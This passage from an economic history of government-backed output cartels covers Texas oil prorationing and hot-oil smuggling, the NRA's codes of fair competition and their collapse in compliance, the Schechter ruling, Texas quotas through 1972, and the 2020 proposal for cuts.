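Prorationing probably still saved oil, but it is hard to tell how much. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of twenty fields in four states. After fifteen years, the ten fields discovered before regulation were producing an average of 8.6 percent of their peak output, and the ten discovered afterwards were producing 73.9 percent. The comparison overstates the benefit of regulation, because a quota lowers a field's peak output, which would raise this percentage even if producers recovered no extra oil.

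### Hot oil

Oil produced or shipped in excess of the legal allowable was called hot oil. Marshall and Meyers describe how producers moved it in 1932:

- Some fitted hidden pipes to carry oil around the meters. One built a concrete pillbox over his well, supposedly to keep out thieves, which also kept out inspectors.
- Some pipeline companies gave the Commission one set of figures and the producer another.
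- When the Commission required pipelines to show affidavits that their oil was legal, shipments by railway tank car tripled in three weeks.
- About 400 trucks carried hot oil to local refineries and tank cars at night.

Estimates of the illegal flow from East Texas that summer ranged from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day. Refiners could buy this oil for about 50 cents a barrel when legal oil cost 98 cents, and large companies believed that most of it ended up as cut-price gasoline. Enforcement was no better in Oklahoma, where tax officials found more than 3.5 million barrels of unreported oil.

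Many producers were short of money. Suppose one had borrowed $26,000 at 6 percent to drill a well and had to repay it over four years. Repayments and interest would come to about $22 a day in the first year. In January 1933 an East Texas well could legally produce at most 31 barrels a day, and the posted price fell to 44 cents a barrel. After paying the landowner the usual eighth, the producer would have about $12 a day, which would not cover the loan, let alone the running costs. Selling another 100 barrels secretly at half price would bring in $22. Members close to bankruptcy had also been the weak point of private cartels, and in East Texas the low allowables were pushing producers toward bankruptcy.

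The Railroad Commission had few people to enforce its quotas. *The Power Years*, a history of the agency by the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, puts the agency's entire staff at 69 in 1930. Texas also had little power over oil once it left the state. The Supreme Court treated oil production as mining, which a state could regulate, but the Constitution gives Congress authority over trade between states. Texas officials could not inspect a refinery in Louisiana, and gasoline made from hot oil looked the same as any other gasoline.

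### Washington closes the state line

East Texas production peaked in May 1933 at more than a million barrels a day. Crude fell to ten cents a barrel that year, and the oil states asked for national controls, according to *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, an encyclopedia entry on the lawsuit that followed. Congress responded in June with section 9(c) of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a law better known for its industry codes. The section let the President ban interstate and foreign shipments of oil produced or taken from storage beyond state limits, and Franklin Roosevelt did so on 11 July. According to Libecap and Wiggins, East Texas output was not effectively controlled until these federal measures, except during the military occupation.

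Two groups of oil companies sued. They won in the district courts but lost on appeal, according to Ballotpedia's *Panama Refining Co. et al. v. Ryan et al*. In January 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down section 9(c) by eight votes to one in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). The Court held that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the President by letting him decide whether to ban hot oil without giving him an adequate standard.

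The ruling left Congress free to ban the shipments itself, which it did in February 1935 with the Connally Hot Oil Act. The act made it a federal offence to ship across state lines any oil produced in violation of state law. The President could suspend the ban if he found that it was leaving too little oil to meet demand.

Texas could now set a limit and rely on federal officers to catch oil that its own inspectors missed. But its producers could still lose business to states that allowed more production. In 1935 Texas, Oklahoma and several other states therefore formed the Interstate Oil Compact, which Congress approved that August. Its members promised to prevent physical waste and stated in the text that its purpose was not to fix prices. The Compact could recommend production limits to states but not impose them. California, whose voters had rejected a market-demand law in a 1932 referendum,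 did not join.

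## The industry codes of the National Recovery Administration, 1933–1935

The National Industrial Recovery Act, which let Roosevelt ban shipments of hot oil, dealt mainly with other industries. Congress passed it in June 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. The Act suspended antitrust law for any industry that adopted a code of fair competition, a set of rules that trade associations drafted and the government gave legal force. In return, employers had to raise wages and shorten the working week.

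### The bargain

Supporters of the Act blamed the Depression on "cut-throat" competition, which they believed had ruined firms and thrown people out of work. They had a precedent in the First World War, when the government set antitrust law aside and coordinated production with large companies. Kirat and Marty's *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* traces the Act to a later proposal by Gerald Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope wanted trade association agreements to be immune from antitrust suits and binding on every company in the industry. President Hoover had defended voluntary cooperation between firms in the 1920s, but he found this compulsion unacceptable.

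The wage rules rested on a separate theory, that if all employers paid more, workers would buy more and firms would need to hire again. An employer who raised wages alone would bear the whole cost while other firms got most of the extra sales, so this theory was also an argument for compulsion. Codes took time to write, so in July 1933 Roosevelt asked firms to sign a temporary pledge to pay at least 35 to 40 cents an hour. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008), a study of why firms first obeyed the codes and then stopped, reports that the average wage rose from 35 to 43 cents in the Act's first year.

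The Act included a power to restrict imports that endangered a code, according to the International Labour Office, which published a collection of the Act and its early codes. The United States could therefore deal with foreign outsiders as well as domestic ones. The Act was due to expire after two years.

When Roosevelt approved the cotton textile code on 9 July 1933, he set his approval to expire after four months unless he renewed it. *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933) records that within a week the applicants had asked him to drop the time limit and had accepted other conditions. He then gave the code final approval.

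### How an industry got its code

A trade association first sent a draft code to the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the scheme under Hugh Johnson, a retired general. Taylor's *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999) explains that a deputy administrator then judged whether the draft fairly represented small firms, large firms, workers and consumers. After a public hearing, the draft went to Johnson and then to the president. The association also had to be representative of its industry and open to new members, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933*.

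The wholesale grocers' code, in the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934), shows what officials checked. Four associations presented the code and were said to represent 75 percent of the trade's firms and 90 percent of its sales. Johnson certified that it would not promote monopoly or oppress small businesses. But a fifth group, the United States Wholesale Grocers' Association, was still asking for a seat on the code authority, the body that would run the code day to day. Roosevelt approved the code in January 1934 on the condition that Johnson consider this request, and gave Johnson the power to overrule any of the code authority's actions.

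A code authority was often simply the industry's trade association, and industry executives did most of the regulating. They had the expertise and a strong interest in catching cheats, but they also wanted high prices, so the arrangement depended on officials reviewing the draft codes critically. The NRA received more than 700 applications in the first six weeks and could not review every provision. Taylor and Klein cite the political scientist Donald Brand's view that the early codes therefore came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

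Taylor picked one draft at random, from the makers of wooden pencils. Their association, the Lead Pencil Institute, complained that low-priced pencils of poor quality were driving out good ones. Its proposed code fixed the dimensions of pencils and erasers and added 25 cents a gross to the price of pre-sharpened pencils. It banned "lavish" entertainment of customers and stopped firms from hiring away each other's workers. Manufacturers would report their output, orders, stocks and prices every month, and an accountant from the Institute would audit them every quarter. Private cartels had used similar methods, but under the code the Institute could have taken violators to court.

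### Machine hours, quotas and bans on new plant

Codes limited output in several ways, including by capping machine hours. The cotton code allowed mills to run their productive machinery for at most 80 hours a week, enough for two 40-hour shifts. Roosevelt extended the code's limits on labour and machine hours to garment makers. In January 1934 the National Recovery Administration temporarily tightened the limits on machine hours for several groups of mills, including makers of combed yarn and wide bed sheeting.

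A limit on hours is fairly easy to police, because a mill that runs all night is hard to hide. But it affects firms unequally. Suppose two mills have 1,000 spindles each, and one runs 120 hours a week while the other runs 60. An 80-hour limit cuts the first mill's output by a third and lets the second produce a third more. If the first mill buys 500 more spindles, it can return to its old output without breaking the rule, but it has paid for machines it didn't need before. Owners of German potash mines and Texas oil wells had responded to quotas in much the same way.

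Some industries tried to limit new capacity through their codes. The iron and steel code barred members from starting to build new blast furnaces or new open-hearth or Bessemer steel capacity. The pencil makers proposed to give each existing plant a maximum share of sales and to give nothing to plants that entered the industry after the Act. Their proposal would also have barred any expansion until the industry had run at 80 percent of capacity for six months. It was running at 35 percent, so output would have had to more than double.

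Direct production quotas, like those in the lumber code, appeared in 91 of the 677 codes that Taylor counts, or about one in seven. At least 560 codes had some rule about prices, and 451 of these used open-price filing, which required a firm to report a price change to the code authority before it took effect. A firm that wants to sell more usually has to cut its price. If its rivals know about the cut in advance, they can match it, leaving the firm with a lower price and few extra customers. Open-price filing could therefore hold back output without a quota, and officials who disliked overt price-fixing found it easier to accept.

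### The Blue Eagle

A violation of a code could bring a $500 fine or six months in prison, and each day counted as a separate offence. Johnson preferred to rely on pressure from shoppers. Firms that complied could display the Blue Eagle, a patriotic emblem with the slogan "We Do Our Part", in their windows and advertisements and on their goods. Roosevelt asked consumers to sign a pledge to buy only from these firms. To keep the emblem, a firm also had to buy its supplies from firms that complied, so a boycott could also threaten factories that didn't sell to the public.

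The campaign was very large at first, and two million people turned out for a parade in New York in September 1933. Johnson predicted that losing the Blue Eagle would be "a sentence of economic death". Henry Ford refused to sign the car makers' code, and newspapers attacked him and several states stopped buying his cars.

Taking away a firm's Blue Eagle was a slow process, though. The NRA set up a Compliance Division in October 1933, with 54 offices and about 1,400 staff. After a written complaint, a field officer visited the firm and tried to persuade it to comply. If that failed, the local director invited the owner in for a talk. Only the national director in Washington could order a firm to hand over its emblem, and only the courts could fine or imprison anyone. The first person to make national headlines for losing the emblem was a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, who promised to take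 immediate steps to get it back.

By May 1935 the state and branch offices had processed 155,102 complaints. They judged 88,872 valid but settled them locally by persuasion and threats. They sent 7,136 to Washington, which passed 2,064 to the NRA's lawyers, and 564 reached the courts, or one for every 275 complaints. At that rate, the expected cost of a single $500 fine would be less than $2, and that of a hundred days of such fines about $180.

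### The compliance crisis of 1934

Taylor and Klein built a model of a firm deciding whether to obey its code. In simplified notation, obeying pays if

p × B + q × F ≥ G + W

Here p is the firm's estimate of its chance of losing the Blue Eagle, and B is the business it would then lose. q and F are the chance and size of a legal penalty. The firm weighs these against G, the extra profit from breaking the cartel's rules, and W, the cost of complying, mainly through higher wages. Firms in a private cartel don't face W, so the NRA's codes gave firms one more reason to cheat than an ordinary cartel would.

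In the earlier example of two firms sharing a market, a firm gained about 127 by cheating on its quota. Suppose each firm could also save 45 by ignoring the wage rules, so that breaking both rules gains it 172. Losing the Blue Eagle would cost it 300, and the legal penalty is 200. If a firm expects a 50 percent chance of losing the emblem and a 20 percent chance of paying the penalty, its expected loss is 150 + 40 = 190, so it obeys. If it learns that the true chances are 10 percent and 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 30 + 4 = 34 and it cheats, although the law hasn't changed. It would also cheat if shoppers lost interest in the emblem and losing it cost only 50, because the expected loss would then be 25 + 40 = 65 even at the original odds.

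The model also explains why compliance could survive the first few violations. When a cheat lost its Blue Eagle, the firms that kept theirs could expect to gain its customers, so they might do better by advertising their loyalty than by cheating too. This worked only as long as the NRA punished cheats and shoppers cared about the Blue Eagle. Otherwise a loyal firm lost sales to the cheat while paying higher wages.

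Taylor and Klein argue that firms at first overestimated the risk of being punished for breaking the codes. Those that thought punishment least likely cheated first. When they went unpunished, other firms lowered their own estimates of the risk and cheated too. David Mason, the head of the Lumber Code Authority, described this sequence at the time. Most lumber firms complied for many months because they feared the consequences of refusing. Then a few violators went unpunished, became "more brazen and outspoken" and encouraged their neighbours. By June 1934 the code had almost no effect.

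Local officials saw the problem earlier. In December 1933 the entire compliance board of Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because federal officials had done nothing about the cases it had sent them. The board estimated that only 30 percent of the city's firms were complying, though nearly all of them displayed the Blue Eagle. Complaints about violations of trade rules rose sharply across the country in April and May 1934.

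The NRA tried to make enforcement look more common than it was. Its chief lawyer, Blackwell Smith, outlined a strategy of "threats" and "tricks" against well-known violators. On 1 March 1934, the day after the wife of Pennsylvania's governor publicly complained about sweatshops displaying the Blue Eagle emblem, the agency called for twelve large firms to be stripped of it. Government lawyers also tried to bring cases before sympathetic judges. In cases decided on constitutional grounds, 80 percent of Democratic judges ruled for the NRA and 71 percent of Republican judges ruled against it.

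To measure how much firms valued the Blue Eagle emblem, Taylor and Klein looked for it in the first 25 advertisements in each of eight daily newspapers every Thursday from August 1933 to June 1935. As many as 44 percent of the advertisements carried it in September and October 1933. The share had fallen to about 22 percent by January 1934 and to about 5 percent a year later. Weeks with more Blue Eagles tended to have fewer complaints about trade rules, with a correlation of −0.61.

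They then compared monthly output in 66 industries from 1927 to 1937, and hourly earnings in 30 of them. Output grew more slowly while firms were negotiating their codes and while the codes were in force, as expected if the codes worked as cartels. When they also accounted for the share of advertisements with the emblem, the slower growth was associated with the emblem rather than the codes, and output grew faster in the months with a code.

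This fits their explanation, but the emblem figure is a single national number for each month, so it will pick up anything else that peaked in the autumn of 1933. Taylor and Klein also accept that firms may have dropped the emblem because their cartels had already failed. The advertisements can't show whether firms had been wrong about the risk of punishment or had been right about shoppers who later changed their minds. The account of the lumber industry and the very low number of court cases are better evidence that firms learned how weak enforcement was.

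### How far the codes worked as cartels

Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation and Maintenance Costs*, looked for the level of concentration at which collusion becomes worth its costs. She found a threshold of 60 percent in census data for 1933. By 1935 the threshold had disappeared, as one would expect if the codes had made collusion possible even in industries with many firms. It reappeared in 1937 at only 38 percent, so she suggests that a temporary suspension of antitrust law may have lasting effects. Firms that had exchanged price lists for two years may well have found it easier to cooperate afterwards. But the threshold could also vanish if concentrated industries stopped colluding, so its absence in 1935 is weaker evidence than its return.

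Three years later Alexander turned to differences in cost between firms. A low-cost firm can profit by undercutting a price that a high-cost firm needs to survive, so a code should be harder to maintain in an industry where costs differ widely. She had no direct measure of these differences, so she used the change in the average size of an industry's plants between 1929 and 1933. Profits rose less between 1933 and 1935 in industries where this measure was higher. She called the test "very rough", but her study of macaroni makers gives the result some support. The head of their code pleaded with the NRA throughout 1934 to prosecute large firms that he accused of breaking the price rules, while departments of the agency disagreed about whether those rules were legal.

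Matthew Krepps re-examined Alexander's evidence in 1997 and put more weight on what the codes contained. According to Taylor and Klein, he found that industries with open-price filing raised the margin between price and cost much more than industries without it. Open-price filing was one of the easier rules to enforce, since a code authority could compare a firm's invoices with its filed price list. If Krepps is right, the average effect of the codes is not very informative, because most of their other restrictions may have done little.

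*Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) uses data on individual cement plants from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Cement is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours and can charge more if the nearest one has high costs. Prices followed this pattern before the Act. Under the codes, the link between a plant's price and its neighbour's costs disappeared, which suggests that the plants had stopped competing.

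The evidence from the macaroni industry is more mixed. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, found that the margin between price and cost did not change after the Act. But prices varied less from plant to plant, changed less over time and responded less to changes in cost, all of which are signs of collusion. These findings are compatible with the complaints about cheating, since the code might have made macaroni firms compete less without raising their profits, especially if some large firms were ignoring it.

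Taylor (2019), in *Deconstructing the Monolith*, stresses that the codes' effects differed greatly between industries and over time. Louis Galambos reports in *Book Reviews* (2019) that Taylor found little evidence that code authorities could keep output far below, or prices far above, the competitive level. Some industries raised wages and shortened the working week. It seems the codes weakened competition in some industries, but few of those industries achieved the large, lasting cuts in output that a successful cartel would want.

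### Whether the policy slowed recovery

The economist Michael Weinstein estimated in 1980 that the Act had raised prices by about 14 percent a year and reduced national output by 3 to 6 percent a year. George Bittlingmayer later found no significant effect on output and argued that cartels can help firms with high fixed costs survive. Taylor objected that neither had separated the cartels from the Act's other measures, which included higher wages and a large public spending programme.

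Taylor's own calculation used ten years of monthly data and held wages and government spending constant. He found no significant effect of the cartels on prices or on the output of durable goods. He estimated that the cartels reduced durable output by about 2 percent, but the margin of error was roughly 9 percentage points either way, so a substantial loss is still possible. The same calculation linked a 1 percent rise in wages to a fall of about 0.9 percent in durable output. The codes' wage provisions may therefore have done more damage than the cartels.

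Some macroeconomists argue more broadly that federal policy continued to restrict competition and push up wages after the codes ended, which kept employment and output down until 1939. The compliance crisis casts doubt on part of this account, because if many firms were ignoring the price rules by the spring of 1934, those rules can't have held back production for long. High wages could have done so, because they lasted longer.

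Rising prices may also have helped the recovery by making it attractive to spend and invest. From July 1933 to April 1934, interest rates were between 4 and 5 percent while prices rose by about 7 percent, so borrowers could repay loans in dollars that bought less than those they had borrowed. But the codes were only one of several policies pushing prices up, so it is hard to say how much they helped.

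### Small firms and the Darrow board

By early 1934 many small businesses were complaining that their larger competitors controlled the codes. In March Roosevelt set up the National Recovery Review Board under the trial lawyer Clarence Darrow. The board reported in May that the NRA had supported monopolies at the expense of small businesses. Johnson rejected the report as superficial and inaccurate.

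The complaint deserved to be taken seriously. A ban on new steel furnaces protected the companies that already had them, and a $500 fine equaled the pay for 1,250 hours of work at the 40-cent wage. In Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, 85 percent of the restaurants gave up their Blue Eagles in November 1933, saying the restaurant code was ruining them. The pencil makers' association openly wanted to protect established firms from cheaper rivals. Johnson had certified that the grocers' code would not oppress small businesses, but his agency had neither the time nor the independent information to test such claims in hundreds of industries.

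But large firms did not always gain. In the macaroni industry, large firms were the ones accused of breaking the code, presumably because they could make money at prices that smaller firms could not match. Whether a code favoured large or small firms depended on which rules it contained and which were enforced, since a minimum price protects the firms with the highest costs and a minimum wage hurts those that have been paying the least.

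### Schechter

The Schechter brothers ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A jury had convicted them of violating the New York area's live poultry code by, among other things, selling an unfit chicken and letting customers choose individual birds. On 27 May 1935, in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned their convictions.

The Court held first that Congress could regulate trade between states, but that the Schechters sold their chickens locally and their wages and sales had too little effect on interstate trade. It also found that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, as it had in the Panama Refining case that January. The power to approve codes was much wider than the power to ban hot oil, because it covered almost every aspect of business and "fair competition" had no settled legal meaning to limit a code's contents. The government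 argued that trade associations knew their industries best, but the Court replied that this did not entitle them to make law. Justice Cardozo had been the only dissenter in January, but he called the codes "delegation running riot" and agreed with the Court this time.

Congress had rescued the oil controls within weeks by banning the shipments itself. It could not easily do the same for hundreds of codes, each with its own rules on wages, prices and output. The Act had only a few weeks left in any case, and the government dropped the code cases that were still in the courts.

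## How Texas matched oil output to demand, 1935–1972, and why it declined to do so in 2020

Oil quotas outlived the industry codes because Texas had its own law tying production to market demand. The Railroad Commission's staff grew about eightfold between 1930 and 1939, to 566, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. The agency deliberately hired new graduates in geology and petroleum engineering. Until 1972, the Railroad Commission decided every month how much oil Texas could produce.

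### How the Commission set each month's limit

The procedure had five steps:

1. The US Bureau of Mines forecast the next month's demand for crude oil from the expected demand for gasoline, kerosene and other products. It then divided the national total among the oil states.
2. Companies that bought Texas oil told the Commission how much they planned to take.
3. The Commission set a total for the state. A Texas appeals court ruled in 1941 that "reasonable market demand" meant the oil needed for current consumption plus a reasonable amount for storage, according to the law firm Sidley (2020).
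4. The Commission subtracted the expected output of wells that were exempt from control.
5. It divided the rest among the other wells by applying a single percentage to each well's top allowable.

Libecap (1989), in *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, reports that the Bureau gathered its data from producers, refineries, pipeline operators and the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association. The federal forecast therefore depended on what the industry reported.

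A schedule, or "yardstick", set each well's top allowable according to the depth of the reservoir and the acreage assigned to the well. Under the 1965 schedule, a well on 40 acres could produce up to 74 barrels a day if it was less than 2,000 feet deep, 157 barrels at about 9,000 feet and 400 at about 14,000. A 1941 law protected "marginal" wells, which produced little oil, from cuts below a fixed minimum.

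The Commission usually announced the percentage as a number of producing days. A well with eight days in a 30-day month could run for part of every day, as long as its monthly output came to 8/30 of the maximum. Kahn (1970), in *The Combined Effects of Prorationing, the Depletion Allowance and Import Quotas*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gives the number of days for several years:

| Year | Producing days | Share of the year |
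|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 366 | 100% |
| 1949 | 278 | 76% |
| 1950 | 230 | 63% |
| 1952 | 261 | 71% |
| 1954 | 194 | 53% |
| 1958 | 122 | 33% |
| 1962 | 97 | 27% |

A low percentage mainly shows how much unused capacity the state had. These figures don't mean that Texas produced only about a quarter as much oil in 1962 as in 1948, because the percentage applied to a growing number of wells and the exempt wells kept running.

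### Why it paid to drill unneeded wells

Suppose buyers want 1,000 barrels a day and exempt wells supply 200, leaving 800 for forty other wells. Each of the forty has a top allowable of 80 barrels a day, so together they could produce 3,200. The Commission therefore limits each of these wells to 25 percent of its top allowable, or 20 barrels a day.

Someone then drills ten more wells. The fifty regulated wells now have top allowables totaling 4,000 barrels a day, so the Commission has to lower the percentage to 20 to keep total output the same, and each well yields 16 barrels. The driller gains 160 barrels a day at the expense of the owners of the first forty wells.

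If a barrel earns $2 after running costs, each new well brings in $32 a day, or nearly $11,700 a year. A well that costs $50,000 would pay for itself in a little over four years, even though the state already had four times the regulated capacity it needed. A driller that owned ten of the original wells would gain 120 barrels a day instead of 160, because its older wells would lose 40, and one that owned all forty would gain nothing. The incentive to drill was strongest for newcomers and small firms.

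The exemption for low-output wells also shifted production toward wells with higher costs. If demand in the example falls by 10 percent, to 900 barrels, the exempt wells still supply 200 and the original forty wells drop from 20 barrels each to 17.5, a cut of 12.5 percent. If demand stays at 1,000 barrels but twenty new exempt wells open, yielding 10 barrels each, the forty regulated wells drop to 15 barrels each, even if oil from the exempt wells costs twice as much to produce.

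The depth schedule had a similar effect. It gave deeper wells larger allowances, which seems fair to their owners because deep wells cost more to drill. Kahn pointed out that this gave producers a larger share of the market because their costs were higher. In a competitive market, the cheaper wells would usually have produced more.

Basing the schedule on acreage should have discouraged drilling, because a producer needed more land to get another full allowable. But the Commission made many exceptions for small tracts. In the Hawkins oil field, it allocated half of the field's allowable by acreage and divided the other half equally among the wells. A Texas appeals court upheld this formula in 1946. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*, the court also suggested that a small tract's allowable had to be high enough for its owner to drill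 and operate a well at a reasonable profit.

The courts changed their approach in 1961, when the Texas Supreme Court struck down a formula for the Normanna gas field that divided a third of the output equally among the wells. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979* notes that a tract of 0.3 acres could produce over 200 times as much gas as a neighbouring tract of 230 acres, presumably per acre. In 1962 the Commission raised the standard area for an oil well from 20 acres to 40, and a 1965 law let it combine small tracts in newer fields.

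These reforms came after most of the damage was done. Resources for the Future's *Oil and the Law of Capture*, adapted from a 1968 book, observes that producers had drilled hundreds of thousands of wells expecting the rules to stay much the same. Small producers in particular resisted unitization, which means running a whole reservoir as one business and dividing the proceeds. It would have removed the reason to drill extra wells, but also reduced the value of the wells they already had.

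### What the unused capacity cost

Between 1945 and 1956, the number of exploratory wells US companies drilled each year rose from 5,600 to 16,200, and the number drilled to develop known fields rose from 19,000 to 41,000. Capacity grew faster than demand, which would normally have pushed the price down until drilling became less attractive, but Texas cut production instead.

Kahn argued that quotas made costs rise to meet the price. Suppose the quotas hold the price at $2.85 a barrel and a new well can produce oil for much less. Investors keep drilling, and the Commission keeps lowering the percentage. Each well's cost is spread over fewer barrels, so the cost per barrel rises until it reaches $2.85 and drilling no longer looks profitable. This would explain why oil companies could truthfully say that their profits were no higher than average while buyers paid far more than it cost to produce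 oil from the cheapest wells. The companies justified price increases in 1953 and 1957 by citing rising costs, which the quotas had helped to cause.

Along with the quotas, generous tax breaks for oil producers contributed to the drilling boom. The tax breaks became more valuable when the corporate tax rate rose from 19 percent in 1939 to 52 percent after the war. An investor in the top personal tax bracket of 91 percent paid only 9 cents of each dollar spent on a dry hole. Kahn blamed both the quotas and the tax breaks, but his figures can't separate their effects.

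Two estimates give some idea of how much the restrictions raised the price of oil. Kahn thought newer, free-flowing wells might have met most of the country's needs at $2.00 a barrel or less, while many older wells would have closed if the price had fallen much below $3.00. A federal task force reached a similar figure in 1970, when oil sold for about $3.30, according to *Energy Imports and Energy Security* from the economics blog Knowledge Problem. The task force expected the price to fall gradually to $2 over a decade if a declining tariff replaced the import quotas.

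A difference of $1.30 a barrel is about $475 million a year for every million barrels sold per day. Some of this was a transfer from buyers to producers and landowners. The rest paid for unnecessary wells and expensive oil, which was a loss to the country. The economist Morris Adelman also criticised the quotas in 1964 for encouraging wasteful investment, as did several others. If Kahn was right about free entry, much of the transfer eventually turned into waste too.

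Some companies probably still did well. The largest buyer in a field, often also its largest producer, usually announced the price. The Commission then limited output to what the market would take at that price. A company that refined its own oil paid part of any price increase to itself, so it stood to gain if it produced enough of the oil it needed. In early 1969 the first five companies to raise their crude prices produced between 63 and 93 percent of the oil they refined. Four that raised gasoline prices but not crude prices produced only about 40 to 58 percent. Small refiners, which bought most of their oil, complained.

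### How the states shared the cuts

Libecap compared how much each oil state's production varied relative to its average. He found that the states shared the adjustments that held up the national price, because Texas politicians could not have let their own producers bear them all. This contradicts the common explanation that Texas was the swing producer, the member that adjusts its own output so that the others don't have to.

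Libecap compared actual output, which is a better measure of who gave up sales than the number of producing days. Producing days measure output against Texas's own capacity, which drillers kept expanding, so the deep cuts implied by the falling number of days in the 1950s don't necessarily contradict him.

He also found that the states raised prices and kept them steadier than private agreements had. Known oil reserves rose by more than 36 percent between 1938 and 1939, partly because of discoveries in Illinois, but the states kept prices from collapsing. Illinois had not been limiting its output, but fear of federal intervention helped persuade its producers to accept a stricter state law. Reserves rose again, by nearly 32 percent, between 1969 and 1970, after the discovery of oil in northern Alaska, with no significant effect on the price. This second case is weaker evidence, because the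 Alaskan oil was still in the ground and could not add to the supply on the market.

Texas preferred that the Interstate Oil Compact have no power over quotas, because formal limits might have let the Compact's commission regulate Texas oil. The states instead used the Bureau of Mines' monthly figures as a common reference and pressed one another to keep to them.

*Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) concludes that Texas's quotas favoured high-cost producers and so reduced the cartel members' total profit. The elected commission had good reason to keep expensive wells running because their owners and workers could vote, whereas a private cartel would have had good reason to close those wells and compensate the owners.

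Most people who bought products made from Texas oil lived elsewhere and could not vote in Texas. *State Energy Cartels*, a law review article on modern output limits, argues that a state that exports most of its oil can gain more from a high price than its own consumers lose. The policy could therefore impose a large cost on the country without being unpopular in Texas.

### Why the quotas needed a limit on imports

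Foreign producers were outside any American state's control. In the invented example, if refiners import 100 of the 1,000 barrels they need, the original forty wells have to share 700 barrels, and each well's output falls from 20 barrels to 17.5. The high domestic price also made importing more attractive, and further cuts by Texas did not remove that incentive.

Crude imports equalled 2 percent of American production in 1937 and 11 percent in 1955. RootsWeb's *Oil & Natural Gas Industry* reports that American demand fell in 1957 and 1958 and the Commission halved Texas's allowable production, but imports kept rising. For one July in the late 1950s, the Commission limited production to 13 days, a record reduction of 384,631 barrels a day. Time reported that four associations of independent producers immediately sent telegrams to Washington blaming imports.

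The federal government had tried voluntary import limits since the mid-1950s, with little success. In 1959 President Eisenhower imposed mandatory quotas, which the Cato Institute's *Lessons Learned, Forgotten* (2002) describes as a way to maintain the domestic price support. Resources for the Future considered these quotas the federal government's most important contribution to state regulation by the 1960s, when the law against hot oil no longer mattered much.

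Refineries received tickets to import a set amount of oil, and a sliding scale favoured smaller refineries. If a refinery could buy foreign oil for $2.00 a barrel instead of domestic oil for $3.30, a ticket for 1,000 barrels was worth $1,300. The government gave the tickets away, so many refiners had a reason to support a policy that raised the price of their main raw material. George Stigler later used the import quotas as an example in his theory of regulation.

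Supporters of the quotas argued that the country needed a domestic oil industry in case of war or an embargo. A dissent to the 1970 task force report opposed lower prices on these grounds. Critics could reply that the quotas used up American oil first and left foreign oil for later. The security argument depended heavily on whether the unused wells would be available in an emergency.

### Conservation, steady prices and spare capacity

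Defenders of prorationing credited it with preserving reservoirs. Resources for the Future agreed that regulation had greatly improved the efficiency of production, though the duty to protect each landowner's rights had limited the gains. But regulators could prevent much physical waste without matching output to demand. In 1948, for instance, the Commission closed every gas-flaring well in sixteen fields, where producers were burning off gas that nobody had arranged to use, and the courts upheld the order. In 1953 it shut down the whole Spraberry field, where producers were flaring 220 million cubic feet a day, until the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could not close wells that wasted nothing.

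Keeping high-cost wells open was also supposed to save oil, because an abandoned well might be too expensive to reopen. Kahn replied that 20,000 Pennsylvania wells were still operating on less than half a barrel a day, so small wells did not necessarily need help. He added that if a price of $3 was good because it saved some oil, then $10 would save even more. Even if the goal is conservation, somebody has to decide how much the extra oil is worth.

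The claim about steadier prices is better supported, although the quotas mostly limited falls in price, not rises. Buyers raised the price in 1953 and 1957, when demand was temporarily strong, and the quotas then slowed or prevented a fall when demand weakened.

Spare capacity was the most valuable benefit in practice. According to The Texas Observer (2008), Texas had unused wells to draw on during the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Six Day War of 1967. In July 1967 the Commission called oil company executives to an emergency conference and raised the state's allowable to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day. A competitive industry would probably have kept fewer idle wells. But consumers had been paying for this reserve in the price of every barrel, and nobody had chosen its size, which was a byproduct of investors drilling too much.

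### How the restraint ended

Drilling eventually slowed as investors saw how long they would have to wait to recover their money, and the number of exploratory wells fell by 32 percent between 1956 and 1961. Demand kept growing and gradually absorbed the surplus. On 16 March 1972 the Commission set the allowable at 100 percent for the following month. It soon made an exception for the East Texas field while it considered whether faster production there was safe.

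Bob McNally, who wrote a history of oil prices, told S&P Global (2020) that the cuts ended because demand had exceeded supply and the United States had no spare capacity left. Foreign oil was also becoming more expensive. *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program* (Cicchetti and Gillen, 1973) lists as causes the closure of the Suez Canal, a damaged pipeline in Syria, embargoes in North Africa and joint bargaining by the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). When Arab producers cut off shipments to the United States in October 1973, Texas had no idle wells to turn on.

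A limit of 100 percent no longer restricted most wells, so nobody had to repeal the quotas. The Commission kept its power to set limits and used it in November 1976 to cut the allowable to 99 percent. The cut was only 7,500 barrels a day and was meant as a message to Washington about energy conservation and incentives for drilling.

### The request of 2020

Texas still had the legal power to limit oil production to demand when the COVID-19 pandemic cut demand in the spring of 2020. The law's definition of "waste" included production above reasonable market demand, except in fields that produced less than 10,000 barrels a day. In March Ryan Sitton, one of the three commissioners, suggested that Texas cut production in coordination with Saudi Arabia and Russia. The chairman, Wayne Christian, said he was open to ideas but had reservations as a "free-market conservative".

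On 30 March, two Texas producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, formally requested a hearing on market demand and an order limiting output from May, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Railroad Commission of Texas Decision on Prorating Oil Production* (2020). They proposed a 20 percent cut.

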